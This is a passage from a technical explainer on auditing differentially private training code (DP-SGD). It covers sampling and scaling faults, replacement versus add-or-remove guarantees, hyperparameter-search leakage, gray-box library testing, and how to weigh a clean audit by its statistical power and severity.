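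On real networks, whether the audit detected the fault depended on what the auditor inserted and on the batch size. Annamalai and colleagues trained a small network on photographs of clothing with a claimed ε of 1. They inserted the canary's gradient and put an opposite gradient into every batch without the canary. The audited ε was 3.46 with batches of 100 but only 0.96 with batches of 1,000, so the audit missed the same fault at the larger batch size.

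They also tried inserting only the canary's gradient, as Nasr and colleagues did in their 2023 tight audits. The audited ε then stayed below the claimed one in every setting, even though the program was shuffling. The example shows why. Without the opposing gradients, the canary's batch sums to 1 instead of 0, and the best threshold for the highest reading gives an ε of only about 0.6, below 0.73. An auditor could therefore run a standard attack on the faulty program and find no violation. If the auditor swapped in a Poisson sampler to match the proof, the audit would not test the fault.

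Finding the violation also takes many runs. One thousand models were enough to show that the trade-off curve of a CIFAR-10 network with a claimed ε of 1 was not the one Poisson subsampling produces. Showing that the (ε, δ) claim itself was false took 10,000 models and a false-alarm rate below 5%.

Some programs do not shuffle properly. When a dataset is too big for memory, a program may shuffle only within a small buffer. With 10,000 records and a claimed ε of 0.1, Annamalai and colleagues measured an ε of 0.09 for full shuffling and 0.29 for a buffer of 1,000. Other programs split the data into batches and then shuffle the batches, so the same records always appear together. This raised the audited ε to 1.00, ten times the claim, but the auditor could detect the violation only by choosing the gradient of every record. A search of public code for ordinary, non-private training found about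 290 files that batch before shuffling, compared with 10,800 that shuffle first. A developer who adds DP-SGD to an existing training program could easily inherit this order.

### Adding a record or replacing one

A correct guarantee may not cover the attack that readers care about. Most DP-SGD libraries calculate ε for adding or removing a record, which limits how well an attacker can tell whether a patient's record was in the training data. An attacker who already knows that it was, perhaps because the hospital trained on all its patients, may instead want to learn the diagnosis. That requires distinguishing between two datasets of the same size that differ in one record.

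Replacing a record can be easier for the attacker to detect than adding one. Adding a record shifts the gradient sum by at most C, but replacing one can shift it by 2C, if the old and new gradients both have length C and point in opposite directions. For a single step that uses the whole dataset with σ = 1, the separation μ rises from 1 to 2, and at δ = 10⁻⁵ the ε more than doubles, from about 4.4 to 10. The general rule for replacement doubles ε but also multiplies δ by 1 + e^ε, which is about 80 here, so keeping δ fixed requires a larger ε.

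*Beyond Membership* (Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, November 2025) audited DP-SGD using pairs of canary records, with each model trained on one record from a pair. In the worst case, the two records' gradients pointed in opposite directions and all other gradients were zero. The audited ε was higher than the ε computed for adding or removing a record, and close to the ε computed for replacing one. The code was correct, and an ordinary add-or-remove audit would have found no violation.

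They then tested more natural conditions by privately training the last layer of a pretrained image network on 500 photographs from CIFAR-10. For each audit, they trained 1,250 models with one record of the pair and 1,250 with the other. At high sampling rates, every type of canary gave an audited ε above the add-or-remove value. One type used the same photograph with two different labels, which is close to what an attacker in the hospital example would want to find out.

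Lower sampling rates weakened the audits. When Pradhan and colleagues trained a network from scratch on shopping records, audits with ordinary records stayed below the add-or-remove ε, and only those with inserted gradients reached the replacement value. They calculated ε by Gaussian extrapolation, but the main finding also holds without it when the inserted gradients are in every batch, because the curve is then exactly Gaussian. A developer who wants to protect labels or other attributes needs to calculate ε for replacement and audit that claim.

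### Choosing hyperparameters

Developers usually train a private model several times with different learning rates, clipping norms and batch sizes, publish the model that does best, and often report the ε of that run alone. But choosing the best model also uses the private data, and an audit of a single run with fixed settings cannot detect leakage from that choice.

If a developer runs a program k times and each run satisfies (ε, 0)-differential privacy, basic accounting bounds the privacy loss of the whole search at kε, which could in principle be large. Jingcheng Liu and Kunal Talwar found a method with a much smaller bound. The developer draws the number of runs at random from a geometric distribution and releases only the best result. The total privacy loss is then at most 3ε, whatever the average number of runs. Nicolas Papernot and Thomas Steinke later improved on this result.

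In *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Xiang, Wang and colleagues audited the whole search to test whether selection leaks that much. In each trial, the program ran DP-SGD a random number of times and released every step of the best run, and the attacker guessed whether the auditor had inserted a gradient canary. In the ordinary setup, the program trained on real images and chose the model with the lowest error on normal validation data. In the strongest setup, the dataset was empty apart from the canary, and the program chose the model that showed the most trace of it.

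| Proven ε, one run | Proven ε, whole search | Audited ε, ordinary setup | Audited ε, strongest setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.86 | 0.54 to 0.88 | 1.17 to 1.19 |
| 2 | 3.59 | 0.99 to 1.41 | 2.09 to 2.36 |
| 4 | 6.79 | 1.91 to 2.13 | 4.28 to 4.68 |

A developer who ignored the hyperparameter search and reported only a single run's ε would pass the ordinary audit at all three levels. The strongest audit's estimate exceeds the single-run ε every time, so the developer's claim is false. But the excess is modest, and Xiang and colleagues say tuning adds little or no leakage under practical conditions.

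For the whole search, even the strongest audit gives an ε far below the proven one, and a better proof closes part of this gap. Xiang and colleagues constructed an artificial algorithm for which the 3ε bound is almost exact (2.96 against 3), so no general proof can do much better. But DP-SGD has a nearly Gaussian trade-off curve, and using the whole curve instead of a single (ε, δ) pair gives a smaller bound. For a single-run ε of 4 and an average of 1,000 runs, this lowered the proven ε from 10.83 to 8.95. The audited ε in an idealised simulation was 4.51. Xiang and colleagues think much of the remaining gap comes from the attack. The leakage depends on the rule for choosing the best model, and nobody knows which rule leaks the most.

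### Code that handles private data outside the noise

Many coding errors leave an audit's score unchanged. A program can use private data to decide which steps to run, and that choice reveals something about the data before the program adds any noise. It can also use the wrong value for the sensitivity (the largest change that one record can make to the result) when scaling the noise, as in the SmartNoise covariance bug described earlier.

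Reused random seeds can make a faulty program look safer. Suppose a bug restarts the random number generator at every step, so that each step of a run adds the same noise. An attacker can then remove the noise completely by subtracting one update from another, so the program offers almost no protection. But an auditor who adds up the scores over 2,500 steps would find an ε close to zero. With σ = 2.62, as in the CIFAR-10 example earlier, independent noise gives the total a standard deviation of 131C. Repeated noise gives it a standard deviation of 6,550C, which hides the canary's shift of 205C.

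Rounding creates another kind of leak. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a gradient plus its noise can take only certain values, and the set of possible values can depend on the gradient. An attacker who examines the last few digits can sometimes rule out one of the two datasets. An audit that compares a score with a threshold does not examine those digits.

### Testing the code with the noise held fixed

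Cebere and colleagues, whose tool found the SmartNoise bug, test the code directly instead of its random outputs. They call this gray-box testing because the tester can see the program's internal values but does not look inside the noise routines. The method relies on the fact that, in a private program, the noise routines should be the only places where private data affect what happens next. If those routines return the same outputs on two neighbouring datasets, everything else in the program should be the same too.

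The tool first runs the program on one dataset and records every call to a noise routine, including its input, settings, output and random number generator state. It then runs the program on the neighbouring dataset, but makes each noise routine return the recorded output. If the second run calls different routines, or calls them in a different order, private data must have influenced the program's decisions. The tool also checks that the inputs to each routine differ between the two runs by no more than the declared sensitivity.

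One of the paper's examples is a program that counts records, doubles the count and adds noise suitable for a sensitivity of 1. On datasets with three and four records, the inputs to the noise routine are 6 and 8. They differ by 2, so the test fails and identifies the faulty call. The test takes two runs, whereas a statistical audit might need hundreds or thousands.

The 13 violations that Cebere and colleagues report were in eight of the 12 libraries, and most did not involve DP-SGD. In IBM's Diffprivlib, a linear regression routine calculated the sensitivity from only the lower limit of each feature, so a lower limit of zero could remove the noise. The same library's logistic regression read the list of possible labels from the data, which reveals whether anyone has a rare label. MOSTLY AI, a synthetic data generator, used two noise routines on the same column but counted the privacy loss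 from only one.

In SmartNoise SQL, a missing logarithm made one formula overstate the privacy loss, so the program used looser bounds than it needed. The bug does not expose anyone's data.

Opacus, Meta's library for training PyTorch models with DP-SGD, divides every noisy gradient sum by an expected batch size that its setup function calculates from the number of records in the dataset. Under the add-or-remove convention, the number of records is private because it differs by one between neighbouring datasets. Cebere and colleagues classify this as a violation for small datasets and say that the privacy loss shrinks as the dataset grows. They found no other bugs in the Opacus implementation. Tudor Cebere had reported a similar problem to the library's maintainers in 2022, and it was still there in the version the team tested.

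For ordinary training, this finding matters mainly if the size of the dataset is secret. If the neighbouring dataset has a blank in place of the missing record, both datasets have the same size and the violation disappears. Under that convention, ε means essentially the same as under add-or-remove. The finding matters more to a hospital that trains on 40 patients with a rare disease and does not want to reveal that number. Cebere and colleagues recommend that libraries either require the user to state the dataset size or release it with noise and account for the privacy loss.

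Audits found no violations in two implementations of DP-SGD, Google's JAX Privacy and TensorFlow Privacy. A separate test with infinite and "not a number" (NaN) values found problems in Opacus, another implementation. Neither clipping nor adding noise can repair a NaN gradient, so a single malformed record can corrupt the model in a way that reveals the record was in the training data. Developers can prevent this by checking the data before training.

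### What the structural tests assume

The basic version of the tool does not check the noise routines or the accountant. If a Gaussian routine samples its noise incorrectly, the tool replays that noise and reports no failure. An extended version runs each untrusted routine many times on its recorded inputs and estimates its leakage statistically, which reintroduces sampling error and the need for enough runs. The tool also needs control of the random number generator, and a developer has to mark the values that should stay the same in both runs. An unmarked value can leak without causing a failure.

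Cebere and colleagues used small synthetic tables, with added records that included extreme values, and they stopped at the first bug in each implementation. Their results therefore don't rule out further faults in the libraries where they found one, or faults in the other libraries that appear only with unusual data.

The structural test would probably miss a program that shuffles its data while the accountant assumes Poisson subsampling. The tool resets the random number generator, so both runs draw the same batches under either sampling method. Each gradient sum then differs by no more than C between the runs, and the calls come in the right order. The statistical audit by Annamalai and colleagues found this fault by attacking the sequence of noisy updates. In contrast, a program that inspects private data before choosing its settings may pass repeated statistical audits but fail the structural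 test on the first replay.

Because the structural test takes little compute, developers can run it after every code change and save the statistical audit for the complete training program, including its real batch sampler. Both kinds of test rely on the developer not having tailored the program to pass them.

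## Weighing a clean result by how well the audit detects known faults

An auditor can learn how much evidence a clean result provides by running the same audit on code with a known fault. If the audit detects the fault, a clean result on other code is some evidence that the code has no similar fault, but if the audit misses it, a clean result is little evidence against faults of that size.

### Audits that found faults

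In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) audited Backpropagation Clipping, a variant of DP-SGD that clips the signals passing through each layer of the network instead of each example's whole gradient. Its developers had published their code and reported 98.9% accuracy on MNIST at a claimed ε of 0.21, a very small value for a model that accurate. The auditors trained 100,000 models on MNIST and another 100,000 on MNIST plus one canary, a mislabelled digit with a checkerboard pattern in the corner. They measured only each finished model's error on the canary, which fell below their threshold for 4,922 of the models trained with the canary and 174 of those trained without it.

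That gives an audited ε of 2.79, more than ten times the claim. At the confidence level used, correct code would fail such an audit less than once in 10 billion attempts. The auditors used separate models to choose the canary from 25 candidates and to set the threshold, then discarded those models. They say 1,000 models, or about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to refute the claim at 99% confidence.

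The cause was a mistake in scaling the noise. The program averaged the loss over the batch, which divided each example's contribution by the batch size. It clipped these smaller contributions, but then divided the clipping limit by the batch size again when setting the noise. With batches of 4,096, the noise was 4,096 times too weak. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier programs with very similar mistakes. They suggest a quick check, which needs no audit, that a batch's gradient is no longer than the batch size times the declared sensitivity. The faulty program failed this check.

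This audit measured only a very small fraction of the leakage. The noise was 4,096 times too weak, which puts the true ε above 10,000 for an attacker who sees every step. The audit detected the fault because it was so large relative to the very small ε that the developers claimed. If they had claimed an ε of 4, the same 200,000 models would have produced a clean result.

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues planted faults in their own code. Besides the weak noise and reused seeds described earlier, they made the program clip each batch's average gradient instead of each example's gradient. All the methods they compared detected a violation of the claimed ε of 1.27, but the older methods gave lower bounds on ε below 10, while the new one gave more than 35. A developer who saw only the smaller bounds might have thought the code still offered some privacy.

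They also trained CIFAR-10 models with clipping but no noise, and audited only the finished models, 1,000 with the canary and 1,000 without. The audited ε was 26.8 at a clipping norm of 1 and 41.0 at a norm of 10, and the maximum possible for an audit of that size was 44.0. The same kind of audit had given about 1.6 for a correctly trained model with a proven ε of 8. So a final-model audit can detect missing noise even if its estimate for a correctly trained model is far below the proven ε. The experiment didn't test whether such an audit would detect noise at half strength.

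### Three planted faults at a claimed ε of 8

*Let's Ask Gauss* used subtler faults, modelled on errors from real code. One faulty version set the noise for a clipping norm of C/2 but clipped at C, so the noise was half as strong as it should have been. Another trained for twice as many steps as the accountant assumed, and a third sampled records at twice the assumed rate. The paper audited each version with the three one-run methods compared earlier, which had access to every step. The table gives each method's lower bound on ε, with its share of the true ε in brackets.

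| Code | True ε | Count correct guesses | Test guesses against a trade-off curve | Fit Gaussian curves to the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.00 | 3.330 (42%) | 4.697 (59%) | 6.651 (83%) |
| Noise set for half the clipping norm | 21.98 | 5.542 (25%) | 9.404 (43%) | 15.835 (72%) |
| Training steps doubled | 12.12 | 4.315 (36%) | 6.654 (55%) | 9.778 (81%) |
| Sampling rate doubled | 18.88 | 5.528 (29%) | 9.365 (50%) | 16.162 (86%) |

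Only a bound above 8 reveals a fault. Counting correct guesses detected none of the three faults, the trade-off curve detected two, and the Gaussian fit detected all three.

Halving the noise and doubling the sampling rate both double the distance between the average scores with and without the canary, relative to the noise. Each method gave nearly the same bound for the two faults, although the true ε was about 3 higher for the halved noise. The likely reason is that weaker noise lets an attacker spot the canary in individual steps, and a score summed over all steps obscures this evidence. An audit can therefore recover different shares of the leakage from two faults of similar size.

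### The smallest fault an audit can detect

If an audit recovers a fraction f of the true ε, it reports a violation only when

true ε > claimed ε / f.

The fractions for correct code in the table are 0.42, 0.59 and 0.83. Under the rule, at a claimed ε of 8, the three methods should start to detect faults at a true ε of about 19, 14 and 10.

The rule overstates how well the weaker methods detect faults, because the fraction of the true ε they recover shrinks as the true ε grows. By the rule, counting correct guesses should have detected the halved noise, at a true ε of 21.98, but at that level the method recovered only 25% of the true ε instead of 42%. Its bound cannot exceed 7.4, so no fault, however large, would have pushed it past 8. For the trade-off curve, a straight line between the bounds for the two nearest faults crosses 8 at a true ε of about 15 or 16, somewhat above the predicted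 14. The Gaussian fit kept most of its fraction as the true ε grew, so the rule works fairly well for that method.

The fraction also depends on the training setup. When *Let's Ask Gauss* cut the batch size from 4,096 to 1,024, the bounds for correct code fell to 2.4, 3.2 and 4.5, because each canary took part in fewer steps. Even the Gaussian fit recovered only 56% of the true ε, and by the rule it would miss a fault that raised the true ε to 12. Changing the learning rate, or raising the clipping norm from 1 to 10, had much less effect. Auditors who cite a published detection rate should check that its batch size and number of steps are similar to their own.

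### From detection rates to odds

A clean result changes how confident we should be that the code is correct. By Bayes' rule,

odds of correct code after the audit = odds before × P(clean if correct) / P(clean if faulty).

If the audit is valid at 95% confidence, correct code gives a clean result with probability at least 95%. Faulty code gives one with probability 1 minus the audit's power. Suppose a developer thinks, before any audit, that the code has an 80% chance of being correct, which is odds of 4 to 1, and that the audit reports a violation for correct code exactly 5% of the time.

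| Power | Odds multiplied by | Odds after a clean audit | Chance that the code is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 76 to 1 | 99% |

If the audit's power is 0.05, a clean result is equally likely with or without the fault, so the developer learns nothing from it. If the power is 0.5, a clean result lowers the chance of a fault from 20% to 12%, which is a small reduction for an audit that may take hundreds of training runs.

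A violation can be much stronger evidence than a clean result. The audit of Backpropagation Clipping would almost never have reported a violation in correct code, so even someone who had been 99.9% sure that the code was correct should have changed their mind. An auditor can make a violation this convincing by choosing a strict confidence level, but a clean result can be as convincing only if the audit has high power, which requires a strong attack and enough data.

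The 80% is a judgment on which people can reasonably disagree. Cebere and colleagues found faults in eight of 12 libraries. A developer who took that as a guide would start from odds of 1 to 2 that the code is correct. A clean audit with a power of 0.95 would then raise the chance of correct code from 33% to 90%.

Code can also be faulty in many ways. Suppose half of the faults a developer worries about are in the noise, where the audit has a power of 0.95, and half are in code that the audit never exercises, such as the batch sampler. With faults in the unexercised code, the audit reports a violation only 5% of the time, as it would for correct code. The overall chance of a clean result from faulty code is then 50%, so a clean result multiplies the odds that the code is correct by 1.9 instead of 19. Repeating the same audit barely helps, because it cannot detect faults in code it never exercises,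 whereas testing the sampler would add far more evidence.

### Why the size of the fault matters

An audit's power to detect a fault depends on the size of the fault. In the every-step audit described earlier, with 2,500 scores on each side and a claimed ε of 8, the two groups of scores are 0.38 standard deviations apart when the code is correct. If the auditor fixes the threshold halfway between the groups in advance and uses 95% Clopper-Pearson limits, the audit reports a violation only when the measured distance exceeds about 0.48. That distance varies from audit to audit with a standard deviation of about 0.036.

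If the noise is 10% too weak, the true distance is 0.42. The measurement would reach 0.48 only if it came out more than one and a half standard deviations too high, which happens about 5% of the time.

| Noise too weak by | Approximate true ε | Power | A clean result multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.2 | 5% | 1.05 |
| 20% | 10.7 | 45% | 1.8 |
| 30% | 13 | 96% | 25 |
| 50% | 22 | nearly 100% | more than 1,000 |

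(The multipliers are slightly higher than the earlier table would give, because this audit reports a violation for correct code only about 0.2% of the time.)

The same clean audit is close to decisive evidence that the noise wasn't halved, but it is almost worthless against a smaller error. A developer who has promised a regulator an ε of exactly 8 has no evidence from it that the true value isn't 9.2. The Gaussian one-run method wouldn't help much here either, because its estimate would be about 83% of 9.2, or 7.6, which is below the promised 8.

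Small faults do less harm, and few people would treat ε = 9.2 very differently from ε = 8. The scaling errors that Tramèr and colleagues describe were large, and even a moderate audit should detect forgotten noise or an error by a factor of the batch size. But a clean result supports only the claim that the noise is not 30% too weak, and the auditor should say that instead of "the code is correct".

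An audit's power also depends on its confidence level. In the example above, the audit would detect noise that is 30% too weak 96% of the time at 95% confidence, but only about 4% of the time at the 99.999% that Annamalai and colleagues suggest for critical applications. A clean result at the stricter level would therefore be almost no evidence that this fault is absent.

### One audit per fault does not measure power

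The table of planted faults reports a single audit of each faulty version. One detection is weak evidence of an audit's power. At 95% confidence, it rules out only powers below 5%, because an audit that weak would still detect the fault one time in 20. At the same confidence, ten detections in ten attempts would show a power of at least 74%, and showing 95% would take 59 detections in a row.

Some of the published bounds probably reflect high power. The Gaussian fit gave about 16 for two of the faults, twice the claimed 8, and ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to bring that below 8. It is less certain that results closer to the claim, such as the 9.4 from the trade-off curve, reflect high power.

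Kong and colleagues measured detection rates for simple algorithms, not for DP-SGD. They ran each of their testers ten times on programs with known faults, using pairs of datasets on which they knew a violation occurred. One program computed an average but set its noise using the exact number of records, which is private. At a claimed ε of 1, a tester that trains a classifier to tell the outputs apart detected the fault in all ten runs, while the other three testers never did. At a claimed ε of 0.01, two of those three did well, but the third, the histogram tester, still found nothing.

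The testers did worse on a faulty version of the sparse vector technique. It has no finite ε, yet it passed every run of the three testers that could handle it, even with 500,000 samples. None of the testers wrongly reported a violation for a private algorithm, so checking only for false alarms would not have revealed these misses.

Repeating a one-run audit 59 times means training 59 models, which takes a lot of compute for a large network. For every-step audits with gradient canaries, simulating the scores takes far less, and it works because the scores depend almost entirely on the noise, the clipping norm, the sampling rate and the number of steps. An auditor could simulate scores as *Let's Ask Gauss* did, but with the noise 10%, 20% and 30% too weak, and estimate the audit's power to detect each fault. Simulation tests the statistics but not whether the audit is connected to the right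 part of the program, so the auditor should also plant at least one fault in the real code.

### Severe testing

The philosopher Deborah Mayo has built a general account of evidence on the same idea, most fully in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018). On this view, data support a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, one that would probably have exposed an error if there had been one. By this standard, the one-run audit that counted correct guesses gave no support to the claimed ε of 8, because the audit could not have contradicted that claim.

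Mayo does not assign probabilities to hypotheses, so she would not use the 80% starting point above. She judges the evidence by how the test behaves when the claim is false. Auditors who dislike choosing a prior can therefore report the audit's power for several fault sizes and let readers apply their own priors.

Severity also depends on the measured values, not only on whether the result was clean. The every-step audit in the last example could measure a distance of 0.38 between the scores, exactly what correct code should give, for an audited ε of about 5. It could also measure a distance of 0.46, for an audited ε of about 7. Both results are clean at a claimed ε of 8.

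A result rules out a given fault with severity equal to the probability that the fault would have produced a larger distance than the one measured.

| Measured distance | Severity of "less than 10% too weak" | Severity of "less than 20% too weak" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 88% | 99.6% |
| 0.46 | 15% | 67% |

The audit with the higher ε is worse news for this developer, even though it looks tighter and would probably impress more readers. A distance of 0.46 is about seven times as probable if the noise is 10% too weak as it is if the code is correct, so this clean result should lower our confidence in the code. A distance of 0.38 is twice as probable if the code is correct as it is if the noise is 10% too weak. That is better evidence for the code than the fact that the audit was clean, which alone favors correct code by a factor of only 1.05.

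It is good for an audit to usually come close to the claimed privacy bound, but a single result that comes much closer than the audit normally does on correct code is a reason to train again and check the noise. To recognize such a result, the auditor has to run or simulate the audit on code without faults.

### What an audit report should state

Annamalai and colleagues found that several important audits do not say which definition of neighbouring datasets they used, or leave other details scattered through the paper. They propose an "Auditing Card", similar to the summaries that developers publish with trained models. It would list the guarantee being audited, the definition of neighbouring datasets, the sampling scheme, the threat model and the confidence interval. Those items identify the claim and the attack. A reader who wants to weigh a clean result also needs to know what the audit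 could have detected. A fuller report would state:

- the claimed ε and δ, the definition of neighbouring datasets, the sampling method, and the exact version of the code;
- what the auditor could see, and any change made to the training program for the audit;
- the kind of canary, how the auditor chose it, and how often it entered a batch;
- the number of training runs, or of canaries and guesses, including those used only for tuning;
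- the audit ceiling for that number of runs or guesses;
- the confidence level, any assumption about the shape of the trade-off curve, and any correction for trying several thresholds or canaries;
- the planted faults, with the true ε of each, the number of audits and the number of detections;
- the measured value as well as the lower bound, next to the values the same audit gives for correct code.

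A clean audit applies only to the version of the code that was tested. Cebere and colleagues recorded the exact version of every library they tested. One of their 13 violations was in the JAM algorithm, whose original research code had the right sensitivity. The error seems to have entered when the code moved to a new package, so a clean audit of the original would have been accurate but no help to anyone running the newer version.

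Filling in part of such a report for two of the audits above shows how much they differ.

| | Tramèr and colleagues | *Let's Ask Gauss* (Gaussian fit) |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed ε | 0.21 | 8 |
| Access | Final model | Every step |
| Canary | One altered, mislabelled digit | 5,000 gradient canaries |
| Runs | 200,000, plus those used for tuning | 1 |
| Ceiling | About 8 | None fixed in advance |
| Corrections | Canary and threshold chosen on separate models | No threshold; assumes Gaussian scores |
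| Planted faults | None | Three, one audit each, all detected |

The audit of Backpropagation Clipping needed no planted faults because it found a real one. If it had found no violation, the empty entry in the last row would have mattered a great deal. Tramèr and colleagues say that failing to find a violation with their chosen canary "would not have confirmed the model's privacy". The entry for the Gaussian fit is more informative, but its smallest planted fault had a true ε of 12.12. A developer who relies on that audit still has no measured detection rate for faults with a true ε between 8 and 12, and simulating such faults would be the easiest way to get one.
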